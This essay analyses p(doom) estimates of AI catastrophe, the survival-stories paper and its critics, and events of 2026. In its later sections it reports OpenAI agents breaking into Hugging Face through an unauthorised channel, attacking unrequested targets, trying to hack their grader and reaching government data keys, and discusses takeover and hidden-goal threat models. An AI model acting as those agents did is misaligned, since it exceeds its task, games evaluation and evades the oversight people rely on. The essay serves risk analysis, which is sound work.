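A few failed forecasts are too small a sample to show how often Yudkowsky is right when he claims to be almost sure. But two of them, like his p(doom), were about how soon a technology would arrive and whether it would kill everyone, so they are a reason not to raise one's own estimate merely because his is close to 100%. They are not evidence about whether training gives AI systems the goals their developers intended, and a reader who has examined that question can judge the argument without knowing who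 made it.

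## The objection that other outcomes are left out

Yudkowsky and Soares defend a figure near 100% by claiming that almost every future in which somebody builds superintelligence with present methods ends in catastrophe. Critics who say that high figures leave out other outcomes are disputing that claim. Stated exactly, their objection is that a person's p(doom) is too high because some futures in which humanity keeps its prospects are missing from the reasoning behind it, or count for too little in it. That can mean any of three mistakes:

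- The tree has no branch for some way the future could go, and its author treats the other branches as the only possible ones.
- The tree has the branch but gives it too little probability.
- Somebody quotes a conditional estimate as if it had no condition, which drops every branch in which the condition fails.

A critic who says an estimate leaves out an outcome has to name that outcome, or at least give a reason to think one is missing. If the critic instead thinks an outcome was given too little probability, they have to argue about alignment, politics or whatever else the outcome depends on. If a conditional estimate has been repeated without its condition, the speaker may have made no mistake, and restoring the condition resolves the objection.

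### The size of the error

Suppose somebody lists several futures, gives them probabilities that add up to 100%, and calculates a p(doom) of Q. The list is incomplete. The futures missing from it have a combined probability of m, and the chance of doom within them is d. The listed futures then have only 1 − m to share. If they keep their relative sizes, the correct total is

P(doom) = (1 − m)Q + md

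and the original figure was too high by

Q − [(1 − m)Q + md] = m(Q − d)

If Q is 90%, m is 30% and d is 10%, the correct total is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%, so leaving out the other outcomes raised the estimate by 24 percentage points.

Even if none of the missing futures ended in doom, the estimate would be too high by only m × Q. To bring a figure of 95% down to 50% this way, a critic would have to find missing futures with a combined probability of at least 47%, and a single scenario is unlikely to be that probable.

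Leaving out some futures makes an estimate too low if doom is more likely in them than in the futures it includes. For example, someone who puts doom at 5% might have overlooked futures with a combined probability of 10% and a 40% chance of doom. Including them raises the total to 8.5%. Showing that an estimate is incomplete therefore doesn't show that it is too high. The objection is stronger against very high estimates, such as 95%, because few overlooked futures could have a higher chance of doom. Similarly, an estimate very close to zero is probably too low if it overlooks some futures, because few could have a lower chance.

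The formula also gives the error from quoting a conditional estimate without its condition. Here m is the probability that the condition fails, and d is the chance of doom if it does. Ana, whose invented tree gave a p(doom) of 15%, puts doom at 28% if somebody builds superintelligence and 2% if nobody does, and she thinks the two cases are equally likely. Quoting 28% as her p(doom) overstates it by 0.5 × (28 − 2), or 13 points.

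The calculation is similar for a branch given too little probability. Ana gives people a 25% chance of containing a misaligned superintelligence. If the right value were 60%, 7 percentage points of probability would move from a branch with an 80% chance of doom to one with a 10% chance. Her total would fall by 7 × 0.7, or 4.9 points, to 10.1%.

The headline that gave Christiano's estimate as a 50% chance of doom left out that he was talking about the period shortly after AI systems reach human level. If he thought such systems had a 90% chance of arriving and doom was almost impossible without them, his unconditional figure would have been about 45%, so the omission may have made little difference. *The Economics of p(doom)* may also leave out a condition. Its table sets the 70% that PauseAI lists for Daniel Kokotajlo beside a scenario with a total of 73%, built from component probabilities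 of 95%, 80%, 80% and 80%. It is unclear from Kokotajlo's quoted words whether he was assuming that somebody builds superintelligence. If he was, the two numbers may not be estimates of the same thing.

Missing branches are harder to find in the estimates of prominent advocates, because most of them have published no tree to check for gaps. Carlsmith and Soares published chains of premises, but every outcome outside such a chain counts as survival, so the chain can omit routes to doom but not ways of avoiding it. The clearest case of missing branches comes from a philosophy paper meant to list the ways humanity might survive.

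### Estimating doom from the ways to survive

Arguments about AI risk usually start with a route to catastrophe, and sceptics reply that the route is speculative. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, starts instead with the ways humanity could survive, and argues that these may be just as speculative. The paper is a useful test of the objection because it builds its whole estimate from the outcomes that critics say are left out.

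They consider a simple argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. A survival story is a type of future in which one of the premises is false. The paper describes four:

- In a technical plateau, scientific barriers prevent AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.
- In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research that would make them so.
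- In alignment, extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals give them no reason to destroy humanity.
- In oversight, some systems do have such a reason, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think each story faces serious obstacles, such as the race between AI developers in the case of a ban.

Their definition of "doom" differs from those behind most other estimates. It covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so severe that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It leaves out a future in which AI systems govern the world but let people run their own lives, although many writers would call that an AI takeover. Their estimate covers a few thousand years, far longer than the century in Ord's estimate or the decade in Hubinger's.

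The paper compares the stories to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in it. Humanity is destroyed only if the danger passes through all four. Writing T, C, A and O for the technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment and oversight:

P(doom) = P(T fails) × P(C fails | T fails) × P(A fails | T and C fail) × P(O fails | T, C and A fail)

The paper illustrates the conditions with two companies that might each send a boat to someone stranded on an island. The second boat makes a difference only if the first never comes, so the castaway needs to know how likely the second company is to send one in that case. The conditions also avoid disputes about which story deserves the credit. If humanity bans research that would have failed anyway, the result is the same whether one calls this a technical or a cultural plateau.

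The paper gives probabilities for several invented characters. Each value in the table is the chance that a story comes true if the stories to its left have failed.

| Character | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
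| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The values in Cappelen and colleagues' table are correct, but there are errors in the accompanying text and the caption. They write that someone who gives each story a chance of between 5% and 25% should put doom between roughly 24% and 81%. The lower end should be 32%, because 0.75 to the fourth power is 0.316. They also write that the strong optimist considers survival 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does. In fact, the pessimist considers destruction 6,561 times as likely as the optimist does, while the optimist's chance of survival (99.99%) is only 2.9 times the pessimist's (34.4%). The table's caption multiplies the chances that the stories succeed, when it should multiply the chances that they fail. Following the caption would give the optimist a 66% chance of doom and the pessimist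 a 0.01% chance.

The paper concludes that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%", and that the strong optimist's position is unreasonable. To support the 5% figure, Cappelen and colleagues imagine someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance. That leaves a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI, so keeping doom below 5% requires at least a 75% chance of survival through alignment or oversight. They call this a strong attitude to adopt, but a 50% chance of alignment and a 50% chance that oversight works if alignment fails are enough to reach 75%. Someone who gave each of the four stories a 53% chance would also end up just below 5%.

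Bentham's Bulldog reached 2.6% in much the same way. He listed five things that could prevent catastrophe, which are effectively survival stories, and gave none of them more than a 70% chance. The method rules out extreme optimism only for people who already accept that most of the stories are unlikely.

### What a 95% estimate requires

The same equation shows how unlikely someone with a high p(doom) must think each story is. If each of the four has the same probability of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, that probability is the fourth root of p(doom). If the estimate assumes that somebody builds superintelligence, both plateau stories have already failed. Only alignment and oversight remain, so the probability for each is the square root of p(doom).

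| P(doom) | Each of four stories fails | Each of two stories fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56.2% | 31.6% |
| 50% | 84.1% | 70.7% |
| 95% | 98.7% | 97.5% |
| 99.9% | 99.97% | 99.95% |

Someone who puts the unconditional probability of doom at 95% can give each of the four stories a chance of only about 1.3%. If the 95% is conditional on somebody building superintelligence, that chance rises to about 2.5%. Yampolskiy's 99.9%, if it is unconditional, leaves each story a chance of about 1 in 4,000.

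Nobody has to divide the risk equally, but the product can never be larger than its smallest factor. A person at 95% therefore can't give any single story more than a 5% chance. A very high figure is more vulnerable than a moderate one because a critic who showed that just one story had a 20% chance would lower the figure to at most 80%, without having to discuss the others.

A defender of 95% can answer that the stories fail together. If AI systems can hide bad goals throughout their training, for example, the people overseeing them later will probably miss those goals too. Oversight could then work well against most systems but have little chance against those that got past every attempt at alignment. Cappelen and colleagues describe the obstacles to the different stories as "structurally independent", but they concede that the obstacles to alignment and oversight overlap, since AI systems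 in conflict with humanity would be harder to control. The more the obstacles overlap, the easier it is to justify a value such as 97.5% for the second failure, though the value for the first still needs a separate argument.

### Too little probability for alignment

*Philosophy of AI* published several commentaries on the paper, including Svarc's *Defending Alignment*, which disputes the probability of an outcome the paper already lists. Svarc argued that Cappelen and colleagues had given no good reason to think alignment unlikely. They had predicted that AI systems would have goals that conflict with those of some people. Svarc replied that nation states do too, and nobody concludes from this alone that states will destroy humanity. That conclusion also requires an account of how conflict would lead to destruction.

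Cappelen and colleagues had also relied on the idea that power helps with almost any goal. Svarc accepted this but pointed out that a father who wants some power to look after his children doesn't want as much as he can get. The idea would threaten the alignment story only if power were the best way for a wide range of AI systems to achieve everything they care about, even when gaining it meant destroying humanity.

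In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues said they had never claimed that alignment was extremely unlikely, and that their point about power only had to lower its chances by "a few percentage points". Because that claim is modest, the paper offers much less support for the pessimist's 10% than for rejecting the strong optimist's 90%. Svarc argued that the case against alignment was incomplete but did not propose a probability of his own, so his commentary doesn't establish that anyone's figure is too high.

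Disputes over how much probability an outcome deserves usually can't be settled by checking against an agreed value. When Bentham's Bulldog and Yudkowsky disagree about ordinary training, at least one of them has the probability badly wrong, but there is no agreed value to show which. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, argue that unrest over lost jobs could create enough political pressure for an international ban on advanced AI research. This argument also concerns the probability of a single outcome, since a ban would make a cultural plateau more likely but would not change the method of estimation.

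### Dung's upper and lower bounds

Leonard Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, argued that the four stories may not cover every way humanity could survive, and that each omission makes the estimate of doom too high. His example is a multipolar future, in which many superhumanly intelligent AI systems exist at once. They keep becoming more powerful, so there is no plateau. Many have goals that conflict with human ones, so alignment has failed, and people have lost control of some of them entirely. Humanity survives because the other systems might stop any that tried to take over. Dung suggests that humanity has survived its own members for a similar reason. No single person can destroy everyone, and large groups that wanted to would find it hard to coordinate.

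The original paper did mention a future of this kind, as an extreme case of oversight. Dung thought it fit poorly there, because oversight in the paper means that "we" detect and disable dangerous systems. Cappelen and colleagues replied to their critics in December 2025 and were happy to add multipolar outcomes as a fifth story, though they were unsure whether many superintelligent systems would be safer than one. Their estimate had left out an outcome, but the omission was mild because they had considered the outcome and only failed to give it a probability.

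If a fifth story has a probability c of saving humanity after the other four have failed, the original estimate is multiplied by 1 − c. If c is 20%, the pessimist's estimate falls from 65.6% to 52.5%, and the moderate optimist's falls from 6.25% to 5%. To halve any estimate, the overlooked stories would need a 50% chance of saving humanity after the other four had failed.

Dung argues that adding a catch-all branch for every other way of surviving doesn't solve the problem, even though it makes the list complete by definition, because a scenario affects an estimate only if the estimator has thought of it. Nobody can estimate the probability of a set of futures without some idea of what is in it. Broadening the definition of oversight to include multipolar futures has the same weakness, since someone who pictured only human inspectors when choosing the value for oversight will still have set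 it too low.

With a catch-all branch, the author at least has to choose a value for c, and readers can then see how much the result changes if that value is wrong. But the value is still a guess, and Dung is right that a complete list doesn't make it better informed.

He proposes using two methods together. Listing survival stories gives an upper bound on p(doom), because any overlooked story would lower the figure. Listing routes to doom gives a lower bound, because any overlooked route would raise it. For a person with several such routes in mind, the lower bound is the sum of their probabilities, adjusted so that no future counts twice. In symbols:

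P(a listed route to doom happens) ≤ P(doom) ≤ P(every listed survival story fails)

Both methods multiply conditional probabilities, and the products can look alike. Svarc notes that one could negate each survival story and get a list of doom stories. But Carlsmith's six premises are sufficient for doom, since a catastrophe follows if they are all true, though one might also happen without them. The failure of the four survival stories is supposed to be necessary for doom, since any one of the stories would save humanity, but a fifth might save it even if they all failed. If the conditions were both necessary and sufficient, multiplying their conditional probabilities would give the exact probability of doom.

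Cappelen and colleagues accepted in principle that their method gives an upper bound, but doubted that the bound was much too high. They compared it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the reasons he might stay away, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. The list leaves out unknown reasons, but it would be odd if he stayed away for one of those. The comparison shows that an incomplete list can still be useful, but people know from experience why guests miss parties, and nobody has seen a civilisation face the arrival of superintelligence.

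### Where the bounds fail

Dung's inequalities hold only if the component probabilities are the values the evidence supports. Suppose each of the four survival stories, and a fifth that the list overlooks, has a 90% chance of failing given that the previous ones have failed. The correct p(doom) is then 59%. Somebody who estimates 80% for each of the four listed stories gets 41%. This was supposed to be an upper bound, but it is 18 points too low, even though the list leaves out a way to survive.

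Small errors in the estimates can make the product too low to be an upper bound. If a person sets each of the four failure probabilities at 95% of its correct value, the product is 18.5% too low. It remains an upper bound only if the overlooked stories have at least an 18.5% chance of saving humanity once the others have failed.

An estimate that covers only one route to doom may not be a lower bound on the total probability, because the estimate for that route can be too high. Suppose a route has three steps, each with a correct conditional probability of 50%, and all other routes together add 5 percentage points. The correct total is 17.5%. Somebody who gives each step 60% gets 21.6% for the one route, which is higher than the correct total.

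The multiple-stage fallacy makes a product too small, which is a bigger problem for the upper bound than for the lower one. An upper bound that is too small may fall below the true probability, while a lower bound that is too small is still valid, only less informative. Someone who never gives a survival story more than a 90% chance of failing can't get more than 66% from four of them, however strong the evidence for doom may be. Anyone who cites the upper bound against Yudkowsky therefore has to defend the individual probabilities first.

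Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, found a problem that would remain even if people chose the right values for the survival stories as they picture them. The upper bound assumes that a survival story that comes true will save humanity. She points to accumulating risks, in which many AI systems of limited power spread through the economy, politics and the armed forces and slowly make them fragile, until a shock causes a collapse. Financial crises build up this way, without any single bank planning them. A technical plateau would stop AI from becoming more powerful, but wouldn't necessarily stop this process.

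Cappelen and colleagues answered that such a future is not a technical plateau as they define it, because the AI systems in it proved powerful enough to cause extinction. This definition keeps the inequality true, but Dung's remark about definitions applies here too. A reader asked about scientific barriers will probably think of barriers to superintelligence, and may give the plateau a 50% probability without considering slow collapse. If such a plateau had a 10% chance of ending in slow collapse, the moderate optimist's p(doom) would rise from 6.25% to 11.25%. Cappelen and colleagues also accepted that there are other ways to fail, such as a race to develop AI that leads to nuclear war before anyone has built a powerful system.

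Vredenburgh also thinks the paper defines doom too narrowly. She would include a world in which AI systems take so many resources that human lives are barely worth living. Including it could only raise the estimate. Cappelen and colleagues doubted that it would make much difference, because competition for resources that pushed people down to subsistence would probably push them below it.

Dung also suggests checking the two bounds against each other. If a person's lower bound is higher than their upper bound, at least one of their estimates must be wrong. Soares's three-premise chain gave 77%. If he counts the same events as doom, his upper bound must be at least 77%, so he must give the four survival stories an average failure probability of at least about 94%, and none of them more than a 23% chance of being true. For Carlsmith's original 5%, the average must be at least about 47%. Both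 bounds must come from the same person, because a conflict between Soares's lower bound and an optimist's upper bound shows only that they disagree. The check also misses errors that push both bounds in the same direction, as when someone exaggerates every danger and sets both too high.

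## The outcomes said to be missing, one by one

People who think high p(doom) figures leave out other outcomes mostly have six in mind. AI progress could stall before anyone builds superintelligence, or governments and companies could halt it. Ordinary training and alignment research could be good enough. Smaller accidents could warn people in time, or many AI systems could keep one another in check. People could also lose control of the future but survive.

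Yudkowsky and Soares have written about all six outcomes, so none is missing from their reasoning. Their estimate is conditional on somebody building superintelligence, so it doesn't cover futures with a permanent stall or halt. They think each of the other four outcomes is very unlikely. A critic can still argue that they give these four too little probability, but would need evidence about each one.

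The six outcomes overlap, so adding up their probabilities would count some futures twice. An accident, for example, would save humanity mainly by leading to a halt or to better alignment.

### Progress stalls before superintelligence

Neither Yann LeCun nor Toby Ord predicts a permanent stall in AI progress. LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, argues that large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, will not reach human-level intelligence. But he also said, in a podcast interview analysed in *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), that people will have AI assistants at least as smart as the AI systems that try to manipulate them. Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027, but his 10% estimate includes an even chance that AI surpasses people this century.

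Cappelen and colleagues collect several reasons to expect a lasting stall. Intelligence may be a bundle of separate abilities that don't add up to one quantity, in which case "superintelligence" may not describe anything. Developers may also run out of human writing to train on, and models may learn badly from text that other models wrote. Cappelen and colleagues think these data problems could slow AI for decades, but probably not for the thousands of years their own estimate covers. They add that a stall at human level might not be safe, because millions of AI systems no smarter than people, running much of the economy and many weapons, could still end up in a conflict with humanity and win.

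The most detailed recent evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and saw no significant bottleneck ahead. The result surprised even some people who worry about rapid progress. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

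The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the finding most relevant to whether progress will stall. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, writing that publishing the details could help other companies go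 faster.

One published detail suggests that some bottlenecks exist. Employees using Anthropic's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. If those reports are accurate, a lot of the work cannot have sped up much. For example, if AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the other 45% unchanged, the whole would take about half as long. The employees may also have overestimated their gains, since people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken without AI.

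Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, instead attributes the acceleration of his company's progress in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and to a lesser extent to automation. A shortage of money or chips can more easily slow progress that depends on investment than progress driven by AI itself, although the latter also needs chips.

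The evidence from 2026 therefore suggests that progress has not already stalled, but it cannot show that progress will continue all the way to superintelligence. A temporary slowdown would affect some p(doom) figures much more than others. Suppose somebody gives a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, as Hubinger roughly does, and a 50% chance of superintelligence arriving in that time. If slower progress cut the 50% to 25% and nothing else changed, the 10% would fall to 5%. A figure without an end date would fall only if superintelligence never arrived, or if people used the extra time to make it safer.

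### Governments or companies halt it

In a 2024 interview that Cappelen and colleagues quote, Dario Amodei said that industries accept sacrifices in wartime because everyone can see the danger, but he said of AI, "Right now, we don't have an emergency." By September 2026 he wanted the industry to slow down. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had started to speed up its own development, and in July a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce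 the risk.

OpenAI did slow down in 2026, but not for long. In August, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. A pause in September was its second in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. That pause lasted about a week, as training resumed on 1 October according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* reports that OpenAI expects to need more pauses.

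Anthropic announced its own measures on 30 November. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the company moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model (one more capable than all earlier models) to help build later ones. Amodei recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he called the company's steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. He also thinks self-regulation is not enough, because one company that ignored the rules could endanger everyone.

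The forecaster Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo at the AI Futures Project, has estimated how much time such measures would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median results from the group's model:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait before new models help build later ones | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
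| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

In the same model, postponing the training run delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this slightly understates the effect. All these numbers depend on uncertain assumptions about how AI research speeds up, but even the longest delay in the table is well short of the year or two Amodei hopes for. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably require an agreement between the two countries.

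Governments have so far done less than the companies. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed in September, is voluntary. The United States and China agreed that month to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to keep talking. Neither agreement limits how capable an AI system may be. President Trump and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, opposed Amodei's call for a slowdown.

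Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also rejects stopping AI development, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first and the world would lose its benefits. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had likened Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50, but changed the 50 to 85 after reading about the 14 days. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models separate us from the danger, so waiting 14 days for each would add up to 12 weeks.

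Yudkowsky and Soares can hardly have overlooked a halt to superintelligence development, since they campaign for one. They give a high probability of catastrophe if people build superintelligence as part of their argument that nobody should build it. If their campaign succeeds, nobody will learn whether that conditional estimate was right.

The events of 2026 make further slowdowns more likely than they seemed a year earlier. On 30 November Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). But OpenAI is still training its models, and its second pause, which it said came at a "real competitive cost", was short. A lasting halt would require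 companies and governments to give up much more for years, and to trust that their rivals were doing the same.

### Ordinary training and alignment research prove good enough

The philosopher William MacAskill reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book and disagreed with its near-certainty. He considers the risk of an AI takeover high but not extremely high, and gives 1–40% as an example range. He wants society to take many protective measures at once, including some that slow AI development, rather than rely on ordinary training alone. In a later exchange he clarified that he was arguing against near-certainty, not against a 10% chance of ruin. His range is compatible with most of the figures in the table of prominent people, but not with the highest.

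Amodei is more optimistic. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and writes that "with the right choices" people can make the risks "very small". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

Yudkowsky and Soares estimate the risk if people build superintelligence with present methods, whereas Amodei describes the risk if people choose well, so their claims don't directly contradict each other. Someone could accept both and still need to estimate how likely people are to choose well. In an invented example where good choices reduce the risk to 2%, bad ones leave it at 60%, and each is equally likely, the total risk is 31%. Amodei's 2025 estimate of 25% was presumably also an average over better and worse choices.

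Humanity could survive without perfect alignment. Cappelen and colleagues point out that AI systems don't need to be morally admirable, as long as they have no reason to destroy us. They might care only about mathematics, for instance. But companies would have little use for such systems and would go on building others. Cappelen and colleagues also expect companies to train AI workers to help them beat their competitors, which would give different systems conflicting goals from the start.

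Bentham's Bulldog, who gives ordinary training a 70% chance of being enough, was optimistic partly because of how AI systems behaved in 2025. Many of them write out their reasoning before they answer. If training tended to produce systems that wanted to take over the world, he would have expected some to consider a takeover in that reasoning, but he knew of none that had seriously considered it.

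The Hugging Face breach weakens that argument but doesn't refute it. According to Amodei, OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task, and they also tried to hack the software that graded their work. This was a serious failure of training, but cheating on a test is a much less ambitious goal than ruling the world. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low. Together, these findings suggest that present methods produce systems that are too weak to threaten humanity but don't reliably stay within their instructions.

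OpenAI later cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its most advanced public model, after it did worse in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Exame repeats. An optimist can point out that the tests worked and the company gave up a product because of them, though a pessimist can answer that a newer model was less safe than an older one even after the company had just spent months on safety. OpenAI also says that its models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. If that continues, developers will learn the least from tests of their most capable systems, which are the ones they most need to understand.

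Amodei finds it hopeful that today's systems are advanced enough to study. He writes that trying to solve these problems in 2023 would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. But Yudkowsky's objection to relying on tests of weaker systems still applies, and nobody can check it on current ones, so we can't use the 2026 results to decide whether 70% or something close to zero is the better estimate for ordinary training.

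### Smaller accidents give warning

The Hugging Face breach was also the first widely noticed test of whether people respond to a warning. According to METR's investigation, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 joined the attack. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would still be less than the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth premise.

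Soares had predicted that people would waste such warnings. OpenAI did pause some of its training, and Amodei cited the breach as one of his two reasons for slowing the whole industry. But OpenAI soon resumed work, and more incidents became known in September. In one of them, OpenAI's agents found digital keys that gave access to data at the US Department of Education, though they retrieved only public information. Companies did react, but so far they have mostly fixed particular problems and carried on.

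Cappelen and colleagues would have predicted roughly this. They think an accident is more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, if AI clearly caused it, and if developers could not easily have prevented it by changing the system. AI clearly caused the breach, but the breach was small. Developers also tend to find something they can change. When OpenAI resumed training in October, for example, it had disconnected its models from the internet.

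The Hindenburg disaster ended the age of passenger airships, and accidents at nuclear power stations made new reactors much harder to build. But most countries tolerate air pollution, which kills about seven million people a year, and cars, which kill more than a million. Cappelen and colleagues add that no successful response to an accident has yet held a technology back for anything like a thousand years.

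Larger accidents are more likely to make people stop, but they are also less likely to happen before it is too late. Suppose a small accident has a 90% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 5% chance of leading to a lasting halt, while a large one has a 20% chance of happening and then a 60% chance of leading to a lasting halt. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one leads to a halt is about 16%, and most of that comes from the large accident. The numbers are invented, but this example illustrates how a series of minor incidents can add little to the probability of survival, even if everyone hears about them.

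Yudkowsky and Soares accept that warnings may come. They argue that a disaster people can survive and correct will probably come from a much weaker AI than the one that would kill everyone, so people may respond with measures that do nothing about superintelligence. They say governments would have to prepare in advance to use a warning well. Bentham's Bulldog replies that a dangerous system will have weaker predecessors with similar goals, and that some of these will make clumsy attempts to take over first. He expects at least one disaster worse than Chernobyl before any AI could take over, and thinks people would then shut the technology down. The Hugging Face breach was far smaller than the events he had in mind, so it doesn't refute his prediction.

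People may also disagree about whether a warning has occurred. Anthropic has set a threshold meant to give early warning of dangerous acceleration in AI research. METR thinks it plausible that the company's July models have already crossed it. A disagreement like this can take months to settle, and The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three more unreleased models between July and October.

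### Many AI systems check one another

LeCun describes a more everyday version of Dung's multipolar future, in which superhuman systems stop one another from taking over. He expects personal AI assistants to block manipulation by other AI systems, much as a spam filter blocks unwanted email. He also expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. Amodei similarly writes that well-built AI will probably be among the best defences against careless or malicious AI.

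Koçak and colleagues compared LeCun's reasoning with Yampolskiy's to find where they disagree. Both men consider extinction unacceptable and agree about what current systems can do, but they differ on how fast new abilities will arrive and whether humanity could recover from a failure. LeCun sees attack and defence as a long contest in which each side keeps catching up, while Yampolskiy thinks one successful attack could end the contest for good.

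In *AGI ruin*, Yudkowsky considered a world of many superintelligences and expected it to end badly. He argued that twenty of them with different goals would cooperate and leave humanity out, because they could understand each other's code well enough to make reliable agreements and people could not. Dung partly anticipates this argument, since he says that having many systems makes humanity safer only if they don't coordinate much.

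The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated a great deal. Amodei describes them as a devoted collective whose members sacrificed themselves for the group's success. But they all came from one company and were working on the same kind of test, so they had more in common than systems from rival companies would, whereas LeCun's argument depends on assistants that serve different people. The breach does show that a large number of AI systems is no protection by itself. About 500 of the agents took no part in the attack, but that would have helped Hugging Face only if they had stopped or reported the others.

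Breakthroughs may also spread more slowly than LeCun expects. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic came largely from models the company has not released. UNN reports that Anthropic has now suspended the release of new frontier models to the general public. Keeping a powerful model private protects people from misuse, but it also widens the gap between the company's systems and everyone else's. A balance among AI systems works only if the defenders' systems are nearly as capable as the attackers'.

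Even a stable balance of power between AI systems might not protect people. Two groups of systems could each be strong enough to deter the other and still divide the Earth's resources between them. People would be protected only if at least one powerful system had a reason to defend them, so this outcome depends partly on someone having succeeded at alignment.

### People lose control but go on living

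In some futures Cappelen and colleagues describe, AI systems rule the Earth but leave people to live in something like a wildlife refuge. In others, AI runs the governments and otherwise lets people flourish, or people worship it as a god. People might also escape to Mars or to planets that don't suit machines. Once AI had complete control, people would no longer threaten it, so its only remaining reason to kill them would be that they use up resources.

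Yudkowsky replied to this in a 2024 essay arguing that superintelligences would not spare the Earth even a little sunlight. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so a superintelligence would lose almost nothing by leaving it alone. But the billionaire Bernard Arnault, he wrote, doesn't give a stranger $77 merely because that is a similarly tiny share of his $170 billion. The comparison shows that a small loss is not a sufficient reason to spare someone. It doesn't rule out other reasons, and a system that cared about people even slightly could leave them some sunlight and lose very little.

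The probability of this outcome depends on the goals of AI systems that don't exist yet, and events in 2025 and 2026 provide little evidence about it. Christiano's 2023 estimates split the probability of a takeover evenly between futures in which most people die within ten years and those in which most survive. Yudkowsky and Soares expect almost everyone to die in nearly every takeover. Both positions are based on reasoning about the systems' motives rather than on data.

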